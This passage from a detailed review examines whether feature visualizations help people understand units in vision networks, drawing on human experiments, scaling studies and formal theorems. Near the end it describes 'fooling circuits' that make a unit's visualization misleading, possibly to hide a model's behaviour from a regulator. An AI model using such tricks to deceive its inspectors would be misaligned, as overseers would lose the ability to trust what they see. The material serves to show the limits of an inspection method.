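κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the proportion of trials in which two people agree and p_e is the proportion in which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more agreement than chance, and negative if they systematically disagree. If two people would agree by chance in half of the trials, a kappa of 0.40 means that they actually agree in 70%.

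Average agreement, both among participants and between participants and the rules, was at most 0.40, so people's choices had something in common but also differed a good deal. Among the rules, participants agreed most with the one that used DeepGaze IIE and least with the one about the centre. This fits the idea that they chose partly based on which square hid the more eye-catching part of the image, whatever references they had.

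People who saw unmodified photographs, alone or in the mixed display, agreed with one another more than people in the other groups did. Those who saw only feature visualizations agreed relatively little. The researchers suggest that people get more consistent information from natural images because they are more familiar with them. People scored similarly with photographs and with feature visualizations, but if this explanation is right, feature visualizations gave them more varied ideas about the unit, some of which were helpful.

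### Units, images and the size of the effect

Scores differed greatly among the 18 units. Participants did very well on one unit in the eighth block, which apparently responds to a combination of yellow and black that is easy to spot in both the varied reference images and the query photographs. Scores for most other units were close to the average or only just above chance. A given unit's scores usually differed little between the displays, so a unit that was hard with photographs was generally hard with feature visualizations too.

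For one unit in the second block, participants scored clearly below 50%. Neither the references nor the query images make clear what this unit responds to, but confusion alone should produce a score near 50%. The lower score suggests that something in the photographs led people to the wrong copy. They may, for example, have chosen the copy that left the main object visible when the unit responded to the background, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

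The size of the effect mattered as well. For each photograph, the researchers calculated the relative activation difference,

d = (a(x at p_high) − a(x at p_low)) / a(x),

which is the gap between the two covered copies as a share of the activation for the original photograph. Suppose the original activates the unit at 10. If the copies reach 9 and 3, d is 0.6, and one of the squares has clearly hit something important. If they reach 8 and 7, d is 0.1. Although every query photograph was among the strongest for its unit, d varied widely, and accuracy tended to rise with it. The trend was stronger in the pooling branch than in the other one.

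Small differences in activation between the squares are expected, because the activation is an average over the whole image. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the photograph, such as grass or fur, a square covering 16% of the area hides about the same amount of the texture wherever it is placed. A participant could understand such a unit perfectly and still have almost no basis for choosing between the squares.

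### Is covering a patch a good test of causes?

Zimmermann and colleagues concede that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that drives the unit. A square that hides a dog's eye will usually hide part of the forehead and muzzle too, so it only roughly separates the eye from the face. The experiment can show whether people know which region matters, but it is less suited to showing whether they know which feature within that region matters, and the case for feature visualizations depends on that distinction.

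*DiG-IN* (2023) makes more flexible edits than covering part of an image. It uses a generative image model to alter a real photograph so that a chosen neuron's activation rises or falls while the rest of the scene stays much the same. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", lowering the activation removed the sand around the crab but changed the crab itself only slightly. A participant choosing between edits like this would need to know that the neuron responds to sand, and a rule based on the main object would lead to the wrong choice. However, such edits also depend on what the generative model has learned about how photographs look.

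Covering a patch also produces a kind of image that the network never saw in training. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of ImageNet photographs and found that the predictions of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, changed quickly, even when the patches were unimportant. They shifted towards unrelated classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the predictions were mostly unrelated to its original content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem, which still affects methods that rely on masking.

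If a square changes a unit's activation by its mere presence, and not only by hiding part of the image, participants are partly trying to predict an artefact. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by comparing the network's five most likely labels before and after covering. The labels agreed in 97.8% of images, and they concluded that the squares had only a marginal effect on the network as a whole. The check is reassuring but not very strict, because they don't specify how many of the five labels had to match. It also tests the network's final output, while participants had to predict the response of a single unit.

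Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, pasted random patches of 48 by 48 pixels into a corner of the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in a network's last layer before the classifier. The average activation fell only from 2.98 to 2.68 in one convolutional network and from 0.18 to 0.16 in another, about a tenth in both cases. A foreign patch by itself therefore has little effect on such units. The squares in the human experiment were larger, and the result may not hold for units in the lower layers, which can respond specifically to straight edges. But one square in a matching colour disturbs an image much less than a grid of black holes, and it appears in both copies, so covering should distort the choice between them less than it distorts the prediction of a class.

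### Causes that reference images leave out

Hesse and colleagues also found that a unit's activation can rise because something is absent, a kind of cause that none of the five displays was designed to show. In the simplest case, the unit has a positive connection to a channel that detects one pattern and a negative connection to a channel that detects another, so it responds most when the first pattern is present and the second is absent. The researchers describe channels in a classifier that respond to features of one dog breed and are suppressed by features of a similar breed, which helps the network tell apart breeds such as Border Collies and Leonbergers.

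If one pattern raises a unit's activation and another lowers it, images that activate the unit strongly will contain the first pattern and lack the second. This is true of both photographs and optimised images, since the optimisation selects against anything that lowers the activation. When the researchers pasted in the patches that activated a channel least, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 in the first network and from 0.18 to 0.03 in the second, far more than with random patches. To reveal the patterns that lower activation, they recommend also optimising images to minimise it, and looking at both kinds of optimised image.

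In the experiment with covered photographs, a query photograph might contain something that suppresses the unit. The activation would then be highest with the square on top of it. Participants could not work that out from nine strongly activating references. Such cases were probably rare, because the query photographs were the most strongly activating of almost 600,000 and so presumably contained little that suppresses the unit. Still, the first experiment had also shown participants weakly activating images, which were the part of the display most likely to reveal suppression, and the second experiment dropped them.

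### Could the task hide a real difference?

Without references people scored 60%, and even the researchers did not get far beyond 70%, so any difference between types of reference image has to fit into that narrow range. The blurred photographs marked the decisive patch in every reference image, yet participants did no better with them than with ordinary photographs, which suggests that the task is not very sensitive to better information. People may have been unable to apply the hint to a new picture, or the remaining errors may have come from trials in which the two squares had nearly the same effect.

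A task of this type can also be too easy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study of feature visualizations in which 191 participants predicted which of two images a network would favour, for 19 image classes in three networks. In a pilot with 42 people and similarly placed occluders, the control group, which saw no visualizations, was right in 83% of trials. When a unit stands for a class such as "white shark", people can tell without a visualization that covering the shark will matter. A control score of 83% leaves less room for an explanation to help than a score of 60% does.

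The two online experiments used the same kind of participants and the same network. Photographs beat feature visualizations by 19 points when people chose between two different photographs, but had no measurable advantage when people chose between two covered versions of the same photograph. Critics of the first experiment would have predicted the loss of this advantage, since typical surroundings no longer give the answer away when both options show the same scene. But their reasoning also implied that feature visualizations would now do better than photographs, and they didn't. A task too insensitive to detect differences would explain both findings equally well, so the disappearance of the gap is weak evidence for the critics' explanation.

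The optimiser may also not separate causes from correlates as cleanly as *Feature Visualization* suggests. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), which introduces a newer method of synthesising images, argues that ordinary optimisation does nothing to discourage irrelevant features that happen to be active together with the target. If a unit that detects an animal's face has become correlated with grass during training, grass can turn up in the optimised image too. If optimised images do include such correlates, no test, however sensitive, would find the full advantage.

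In their abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues report "no evidence" that feature visualizations give people a better causal understanding than simpler displays, and the data support that wording. In their closing discussion, they go further and conclude that the method does not provide causal understanding beyond what much simpler baselines offer. That conclusion holds only if the task could have detected such understanding, which is uncertain from the scores. The experiment does shift the burden of proof to those who claim that optimised images improve causal understanding. The earlier evidence for that claim was a few pairs of pictures that looked convincing, and the first controlled test failed to find the improvement.

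### Intervening on the input and intervening on the unit

In causal research, an intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what follows, as opposed to watching what happens to occur together. A network offers more than one place to do this. The image x determines the unit's activation a, and the activation in turn influences the network's output y:

x → a → y.

Covering a patch changes the image x, and measuring the unit's activation a afterward shows what makes the unit respond. An experimenter can instead leave the image alone, set a to zero or a high value, and measure the network's output y, which shows how the unit affects the rest of the network. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only whether people could predict the result of changing the image.

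A person can correctly predict how an image affects a unit and still be wrong about how the unit affects the network's output. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, participants may correctly predict that covering the eyes will lower its activation. They still can't tell whether the network uses the unit to recognise huskies, to rule out cats, or hardly at all, because that depends on the unit's connections to later layers. An engineer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour by switching off a unit needs to know about those connections, and this experiment could not show whether feature visualizations help with that.

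Researchers have checked explanations by intervening on the unit. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* includes a test called ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's real activation with the one its explanation predicts and measures how much the network's output changes. If the output stays nearly the same, the explanation has captured what later layers use from that neuron. The result doesn't depend on whether a person can apply the explanation.

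In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the display for a learned visual feature contains an image that activates the feature strongly, one that activates it weakly, and reconstructions of an image after the researchers turned the feature down or up. Whoever reads the display describes the feature in one sentence, which must be good enough to predict which of two new images activates the feature more. The test is therefore still about activation, although the display includes the results of an intervention. Testing whether people can predict the effect of setting a feature by hand requires a different experiment, like those researchers have since run on features of language models.

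## Larger models and less extreme images

Both experiments on units used the same network, InceptionV1, and photographs from the ends of the activation ranking. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first experiment on nine networks of different sizes. For two of these networks, they also made the task harder by choosing less extreme query images.

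Researchers had reasons to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make mistakes more like people's, so they may also rely on patterns that people recognise. A larger network also has more units, so there is less pressure for one unit to respond to several unrelated things.

### Nine networks

The oldest and smallest network is InceptionV1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet. It has 6.8 million parameters, the values learned in training. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network. WideResNet-50 has more channels per layer than ResNet-50, and DenseNet-201 has more layers. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of moving filters across the image.

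Each of the remaining three networks has the same design as one of these but was trained differently. Two are CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which learned from 400 million captioned images, while the ordinary versions learned from about one million labelled photographs. The third, which the paper calls robust, is a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples. The CLIP networks are an imperfect test of dataset size because they also learned a different task, matching images with captions.

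The researchers sampled 84 units from each network, each time picking a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Sampling directly from all units would have favoured later layers, which have more units in convolutional networks. The researchers based the sample size on a pilot study in which the first authors and other lab members compared GoogLeNet with the robust ResNet-50. The average scores differed by ten percentage points, and the researchers decided that a difference of at least this size would matter in practice. They calculated that they needed 86 units per network to detect it reliably, and settled on 84 so that the trials divided evenly among participants.

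Feature visualizations needed more preparation. Earlier researchers had mostly tuned the optimiser's settings for GoogLeNet, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings varied between networks and sometimes between units in the same layer. They therefore wrote a procedure that chooses the settings for each unit. It runs the optimiser for at least 2,500 steps, then stops once the gradient no longer shrinks. It also searches for the largest weight of the diversity term at which the synthetic images still activate the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. The researchers made no feature visualizations for the two transformers because they did not trust the one available method, which they thought amounted to a random search.

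### Participants and answers

Trials had the same layout as in the first experiment, and the researchers again recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant completed 40 main trials, each about a different unit, so they could not use the feedback from one trial to learn about the unit in a later trial.

For each network and each kind of reference image, the researchers recruited people until 63 had passed the checks. This gave 30 answers per unit, three for each of ten sets of images. That is enough to compare networks, but the scores for single units are still uncertain. If people have an 80% chance of being right about a unit, its measured score will typically be off by about seven percentage points.

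The checks resembled those of the 2021 experiment. The researchers collected 133,310 answers, of which 76,000 passed. Another 10,570 failed only because the person had already taken part. The other 46,740, more than a third of the total, came from people who failed at least one other check. The scores therefore describe people who were paying attention, who may also be somewhat better at the task than average.

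The researchers published the accepted and rejected answers as a dataset, along with the images participants saw, their confidence and their reaction times. The first release, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), contains over 120,000 answers, of which over 69,000 were accepted, slightly fewer than the paper reports. The paper also reports 767 units, although nine networks with 84 units each make 756, and doesn't explain the difference. The extra units probably come from the difficulty test described below, for which the researchers accidentally changed some of the units.

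The study cost about 12,000 dollars, nearly all of which went to the participants. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars. A main purpose of the dataset was to let others develop automatic substitutes for human participants, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later used it to validate one in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

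### Larger networks are no easier to predict

With photographs as references, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials, whichever network the unit came from. If they guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials. They did no better with any other network than with GoogLeNet, and did worse with the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The data support the paper's claim that none of the newer networks is easier to interpret, but not the stronger claim on the study's project page that GoogLeNet "is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models".

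Better classifiers weren't easier to interpret either. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranges from about 60% to about 85%, but participants' scores with photographs varied much less and weren't related to the network's accuracy. With feature visualizations, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. The researchers also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions resemble people's, and the higher-ranked networks were no easier to interpret.

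The experiment covered a modest range of network sizes by the standards of 2023. ConvNeXt has about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters already existed. The researchers could not test that model because its developers had not released it, though they think testing more networks is unlikely to change the findings drastically. They also planned the study to detect differences of ten points, so it could have missed a gain of three or four. Still, the result counts strongly against the hope that units become much easier to understand simply because networks get larger.

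Feature visualizations helped less than photographs for all seven networks that had them. In the first experiment, the visualizations might have done worse because their settings were not adjusted to each layer, but here the procedure adjusted the settings to each unit. However, it chose them by how strongly the resulting images activated the unit, which does not guarantee that people can interpret the images.

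Participants were also worse at judging their own answers with feature visualizations than with photographs. Confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones for almost all networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw feature visualizations. People who use feature visualizations therefore can't rely on their confidence to decide which of their guesses to trust.

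The robust ResNet-50 was the one clear success for synthetic images. Participants did substantially better with its feature visualizations than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Researchers had predicted something like this, because in a network that resists adversarial examples, the optimiser should find fewer noisy patterns that activate a unit but mean nothing to people. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful.

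### Which units are easy

Scores varied much more between units of the same network than between networks, and the researchers looked for properties that would predict which units are easy to interpret. A unit's depth in the network mostly did not, but in the two CLIP networks, units in later layers had higher scores. The correlation between a layer's position and its average score was 0.64 for the CLIP transformer and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet, compared with 0.26 and 0.16 for the same designs trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. Such a shift would not show up in a network's average score.

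Neither the contrast within a unit's activation grid nor the rarity of its responses was strongly related to people's scores. A unit that responds at one spot in the image might have been easier to predict than one whose response spreads over the whole picture, since people can see what is at the spot. A unit that rarely responds might have been easier because it presumably responds to something specific.

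A unit's score with one kind of reference image also did not always predict its score with the other. The correlation between scores with photographs and scores with feature visualizations ranged from 0.11, for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet, to 0.46 for WideResNet-50. Noise explains some of this weakness, since each score rests on only 30 answers, but the correlations would probably be higher if difficulty depended only on the unit. How hard a unit is to predict seems to depend partly on how researchers display it, so a low score with one kind of image doesn't prove that the unit is incomprehensible.

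### Making the query images less extreme

All the scores so far come from the easiest version of the task. The researchers ranked ImageNet's training photographs by how strongly they activate a unit, took the top 180 as candidates for the reference images, and chose the strongly activating query images from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating images the same way from the bottom of the ranking. Since there are about a million photographs, these query images are in the top or bottom 0.02%.

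Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet with less extreme query images. The strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version, and the 85th in the very hard version. The weakly activating photograph became less extreme in the same way. The reference images did not change, so participants still used extreme examples to work out what the unit responds to.

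Scores fell sharply when the query images moved to the 99th percentile, and they kept falling as the images became less extreme. The paper shows these scores in a bar chart without exact percentages. According to the main text, the researchers left feature visualizations out of the hard condition because the easy scores were already low, but the chart includes a harder condition for ResNet-50's feature visualizations, in which participants scored close to chance.

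The researchers describe the step to the 99th percentile as small, but in a ranking of a million photographs it moves the query image from about 190th place to about 10,000th. Still, a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others, and most people would expect an explanation of the unit to cover it.

Almost every unit became harder to predict. How much a unit's score fell had little to do with how well people had done on it in the easy version, so a unit that looks well understood from extreme images may not look that way with less extreme ones. This is partly a statistical effect, because some units scored very high in the easy version by luck and would have scored lower in a second run anyway. Because of the oversight with the units, only 63 were common to all difficulty levels. The researchers repeated the analysis with those 63 and saw the same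 rapid decline.

One of the two photographs always activates the unit more, so a person who knew exactly how the unit works would answer every trial correctly at any difficulty. The decline in accuracy therefore shows limits in what participants had learned from the references. It may also reflect limits of perception, because the pattern that activates a unit may be smaller, fainter or partly hidden in a photograph that activates it less strongly, and a participant who knows what to look for may still miss it. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

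### Does one smooth distribution mean one cause?

The test would be unfair if a unit behaved differently at different levels of activation. For example, most photographs might give low activations while a small, separate group gives very high ones. The reference images would then all come from the small group and could not help participants judge a query image from outside it. In a histogram of the unit's activations, the small group would appear as a second peak.

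To check for this, the researchers plotted histograms of the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. Each had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. The researchers concluded that the harder query images belong to the same group as the easy ones and probably reflect similar behaviour.

The check has two weaknesses. The 15 units come from GoogLeNet, while the difficulty test used ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. More importantly, a histogram shows how many photographs produce each activation but not what is in them, so two unrelated kinds of photograph can easily combine into one smooth curve.

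Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 photographs show skiing. Their activations follow a bell curve centred on 4, and those of the other photographs follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 2. The combined histogram has a single peak, because two bell curves of equal width always merge into one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. But the share of photographs that show skiing falls from more than nine in ten in the top 0.02% to about a third at the 99th percentile and less than a tenth at the 95th.

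A participant who saw the references for this unit would rightly conclude that it responds to skiing. At the 95th percentile, knowing this would not help in most trials, because neither query photograph would show skiing. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a real neuron that behaves like this, with a response that shifts from skiing to dogs.

A smooth histogram therefore rules out only a sharply separate group at the top. It does not show whether people did worse because they misunderstood what the unit responds to, or because the references never showed them the other things it responds to. Either way, they could not predict the unit's behaviour outside the extremes, so the practical warning about reference images still holds.

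### Two claims about understanding a unit

The difficulty test separates two claims that the first experiments did not distinguish. The first is that people can recognise a unit's strongest inputs, so that after seeing the references they can tell a photograph at the very top of the ranking from one at the very bottom. The second is that people know the unit's behaviour over its whole range, so that for any two photographs in the dataset they can say which activates the unit more, or even estimate by how much.

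Scores of 92% in the laboratory and about 80% online are good evidence that people can often recognise the strongest inputs. They provide almost no evidence about the whole range, since the query images in the later study came from about 0.04% of the photographs. The experiment with covered patches has the same limitation because it also took its query photographs from the top of the ranking.

Recognising the strongest inputs is enough to find the most typical examples of what a unit responds to. But an engineer who wants to know why a network misclassified an ordinary photograph needs to understand the whole range of activations, because that photograph probably activates most units moderately. Moderate activations are far more common than very high ones, and these experiments did not examine whether their combined effect on later layers is small enough to ignore, even if very high activations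 may have the largest effect individually.

### Testing descriptions on all kinds of images

Written descriptions of units raise the same problem, and Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested them against the whole range of activations. Several automatic methods produce a short description of each unit, such as "ground beetle". Earlier studies judged these descriptions by showing people the images that activate the unit most and asking how well the description fits them. A description that is too broad does well in such a test. If a unit responds to dogs, "animal" fits all of its top images, even though photographs of cats and fish leave the unit inactive. The test also ignores whatever the unit responds to more weakly.

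Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure how closely the presence of the described concept follows the unit's activation across all N photographs in a dataset. Their score is the Pearson correlation

ρ = (1/N) · Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c),

where a_i is the activation on photograph i, c_i is 1 if the photograph contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the two quantities. If a proportion p of the photographs contains the concept, the formula simplifies to

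ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ_a,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. A concept in one of every ten photographs reaches a correlation of 0.3 if it raises the activation by one standard deviation. A concept in one of every thousand reaches only about 0.19 even if it raises the activation by six. Low correlations are therefore normal for specific descriptions, and a specific description that is accurate can score below a broad one.

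Calculating the score exactly would require people to label every photograph. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so at 0.4 cents per label and three people per photograph, scoring a single description would cost $600. Labeling a random sample of 90 photographs would be cheap but nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs contain the concept, the sample will include none of them about 91% of the time.

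The researchers solve this with importance sampling, which picks informative photographs more often and gives them less weight to compensate. The most informative photographs are those that contribute most to the sum in the formula, especially ones that activate the unit strongly and contain the concept. The researchers don't know in advance which photographs contain it, so they make a rough guess using SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. In their tests, this method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

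Careless labeling is the other difficulty. The researchers asked nine people to label each of 300 photographs for five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and estimated that an individual label is wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a labeler with that error rate would wrongly report it in about 6,500 photographs and correctly report it in only 43 or 44.

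Their remedy uses Bayes' rule, which combines the labels with a prior probability that the concept is present. If α of m people see the concept and each errs with probability η, the probability that the photograph really contains it is

P = β(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) / [β(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) + (1 − β) η^α (1 − η)^(m−α)],

where β is the prior. With a prior of 1% and η = 0.13, two people who both see the concept raise its probability only to about 31%. If SigLIP's guess sets the prior at 50%, the same two answers raise it to about 98%. Using SigLIP's guesses as priors cut the required number of labels by roughly another factor of five. The combined saving is about 150-fold. The final study collected two labels for each of 90 photographs per description and cost 720 dollars for 1,000 descriptions, instead of an estimated 108,000.

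Five methods produced those descriptions, each for the same 100 random units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. INVERT chooses a concept by comparing activations with labels, and CLIP-Dissect does so by comparing them with the outputs of an image–text model. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models to write the description. The fifth method, from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, can combine several weighted concepts but was limited to one here. The average correlations were as follows.

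| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | Transformer, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only method that fits the whole range of activations, while methods that use only the top images produce descriptions that are too specific. They had expected the language models to do better, but the models' descriptions were sometimes very accurate and varied a lot in quality.

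Two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations, and the version they tested relies on SigLIP, which was also used to help choose the photographs and set the priors. This overlap probably doesn't explain the method's lead, because Linear Explanations also ranked first with the fixed prior, which doesn't use SigLIP's estimate for each photograph. For ResNet-50, though, the lead with the fixed prior is only about 0.02, and each score has a standard error of just over 0.01.

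A preliminary comparison used SigLIP instead of people for the labelling. For ResNet-50, a version of Linear Explanations that draws its concepts from ImageNet's labels scored 0.18 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with about four. Many units in that layer evidently respond to more than a single concept can describe, as one would expect if the photographs further down the ranking differ from those at the top.

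Participants marked which photographs contained a concept such as "ground beetle", and a program compared their marks with the unit's activations. Because participants never predicted activations themselves, the method measures how accurate a description is, and people who read an accurate description might still apply it badly. The method may also favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge, because the participants weren't specialists. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The researchers expect descriptions based on top images to do better for these features than for units, because each feature should respond to fewer unrelated things.

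## Why optimised images help less than photographs

When people had to choose between two different photographs, they did better with photographs as references than with optimised images, whichever network the unit came from. Part of that advantage may arise because the query images are photographs too, but this doesn't explain what people miss in an optimised image. Researchers have suggested several reasons why optimised images help less, and more than one may be right. Optimised images activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The techniques that make them easier to interpret may add content of their own. Knowing which image activates a unit most reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. The network may also process optimised images differently from photographs.

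### Activations that no photograph reaches

The optimised images in the first experiment activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, although those photographs came from the top of the ranking. Averaging over the grid probably contributes, because repeating a pattern wherever it fits raises the average. Suppose an eye in a photograph produces a response of 49 at four of a grid's 196 positions and zero elsewhere. The activation is then 1, and repeating the eye until 40 positions respond this strongly raises it to 10. Repetition is a common flaw of optimised images, and Görgün and colleagues also link it to the way these methods drive activations up. Someone who sees the repeated eyes has to imagine what a single eye of ordinary strength would look like in a real scene.

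Borowski and colleagues matched the activations by stopping the optimiser as soon as an image activated the unit about as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images looked no more like photographs than ordinary feature visualizations do, had much less colour contrast, and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

The optimiser evidently reaches the activation of the best photographs before its image becomes recognisable. A clear photograph of a dog and a faint, nearly meaningless pattern can therefore produce the same activation. With this method, researchers could not make images that were both readable to people and natural in their activations. They still don't know how much the excess activation lowers people's scores, because Borowski and colleagues judged the early-stopped images by eye and reported no test of them with participants. The later study of nine networks didn't answer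 this question either, because its procedure kept the synthetic images' activations at least as high as those of any photograph.

### What regularisation adds and removes

Every legible feature visualization is a compromise between activating the unit and looking like a natural image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to optimise images for the output classes of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. With the usual random transformations, the images reached an average class value of 3.22. Without them, the average rose to 12.4, but the images were further from real photographs on two measures of realism. The transformations therefore reduced the activation by about three quarters.

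It is hardest to tell how much of an image comes from the constraint when a generative model makes the image realistic. Fel and colleagues avoid such models because nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the network's. They also concede that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious pattern the network relies on, so a constraint can hide such patterns.

Borowski and colleagues go further, suggesting that if regularisation is meant to give optimised images natural structure, natural images may be enough on their own.

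Noise and its suppression can't explain the whole gap, though, because photographs still helped people much more than optimised images did for the robust ResNet-50, where the optimiser has fewer noisy patterns to suppress.

### A peak does not determine the other values

Suppose that two units both respond to stripes (s) and to the colour red (r), each measured from 0 to 1, but weight them differently:

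stripe unit = 0.9s + 0.1r, red unit = 0.1s + 0.9r.

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when s and r are both 1, so they have the same ideal feature visualization, a picture of bold red stripes. But they respond very differently to ordinary photographs.

| Image | Stripes | Red | Stripe unit | Red unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Tomato | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

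A participant who has seen only an optimised image of red stripes can't tell whether the unit responds more to the zebra or the tomato. The photographs that activate the unit most would usually show which. Few photographs contain bold red stripes, so most of the stripe unit's exemplars would be striped things of various colours, and most of the red unit's exemplars would be red things with and without stripes. But if everything striped in the collection were also red, the photographs would mislead people just as the optimised image does.

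Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) formalised the argument as theorems in *Don't trust your eyes*. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns every image a value between 0 and 1. A feature visualization gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those two values. The viewer then needs a rule for predicting the value of every other image from this information.

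One rule is always available, which is to predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. Its error can never exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule guarantees anything better. For any function f and any rule, there is another function f′ with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f′max − f′min) / 2.

This holds for arbitrary functions and for neural networks, including those fitted to training data. It even holds for monotonic functions, which never fall as an input rises. A second theorem shows that there is also no guaranteed rule for the easier question of whether an image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

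Guarantees are possible only if the viewer already knows a great deal about the function. If it is a straight line in one variable, for example, the two points determine it completely. Two points are not enough for a linear function of two variables, as the stripe unit and the red unit show. If the viewer knows a low limit on how quickly the value can change between images, they can answer the easier question but cannot predict the value exactly.

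These worst-case results assume a viewer who knows only the two extreme images and the general type of function, and a single misleading function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Participants in the first experiment saw nine images for each extreme and knew what photographs look like. Units in trained networks presumably also respond similarly to similar images, so people could do well above chance without any guarantee.

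The theorems also don't explain why photographs did better. Nine photographs give a function's values at only nine points, and in principle the function could take any value elsewhere. The most plausible explanation is that photographs resemble the images people have to judge.

### Networks that display one thing and respond to another

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit responds to relevant images. They call a visualization method unreliable if this is possible.

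Their first construction, which they call a fooling circuit, adds a few units to InceptionV1. Suppose that one existing unit, F, responds to feathers and another, D, to doughnuts. The researchers train a small classifier, E, whose output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then wire up three further units, which in essence compute

B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

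where k is a very large number. When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is pushed to zero and A equals F. The new unit A then responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts. When someone runs feature visualization on A, the optimiser starts from noise, so E is 0. Now C is zero and A equals D, and the optimiser draws a doughnut.

The classifier can easily tell optimised images from photographs, because optimised images look synthetic at every stage of the optimisation. In a test, it was right for 99.49% of the images. The researchers shuffled the visualizations of the whole last layer by copying the circuit for every unit in it. The network still classified photographs almost as well as before, with accuracy on ImageNet falling from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, a unit's visualization showed the Mona Lisa.

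Their other construction needs no classifier, because it uses the gap in activation between photographs and optimised images. In one layer of ResNet-50, the researchers added units that respond only above the highest activation that any natural image produces. Photographs never activate these units, but the optimisation process does, and from then on the added units determine the visualization. All 512 units of the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

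A company could in theory use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who inspects feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues think this will rarely be plausible and present the constructions mainly as a proof of concept. An inspector who also looked at the strongest photographs for unit A would see feathers and notice the mismatch. But Geirhos and colleagues warn that other work has found ways to manipulate natural exemplars too.

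### What happens in an unaltered network

The human experiments used unmodified networks, so Geirhos and colleagues checked whether an unmodified InceptionV1 also processes optimised images and photographs differently. They chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. They reasoned that if an optimised image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

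For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, then rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity of photographs from different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored roughly 0, meaning that their activations resembled those of photographs of their own class no more than those of photographs of other classes. Similarity rose only in the last third.

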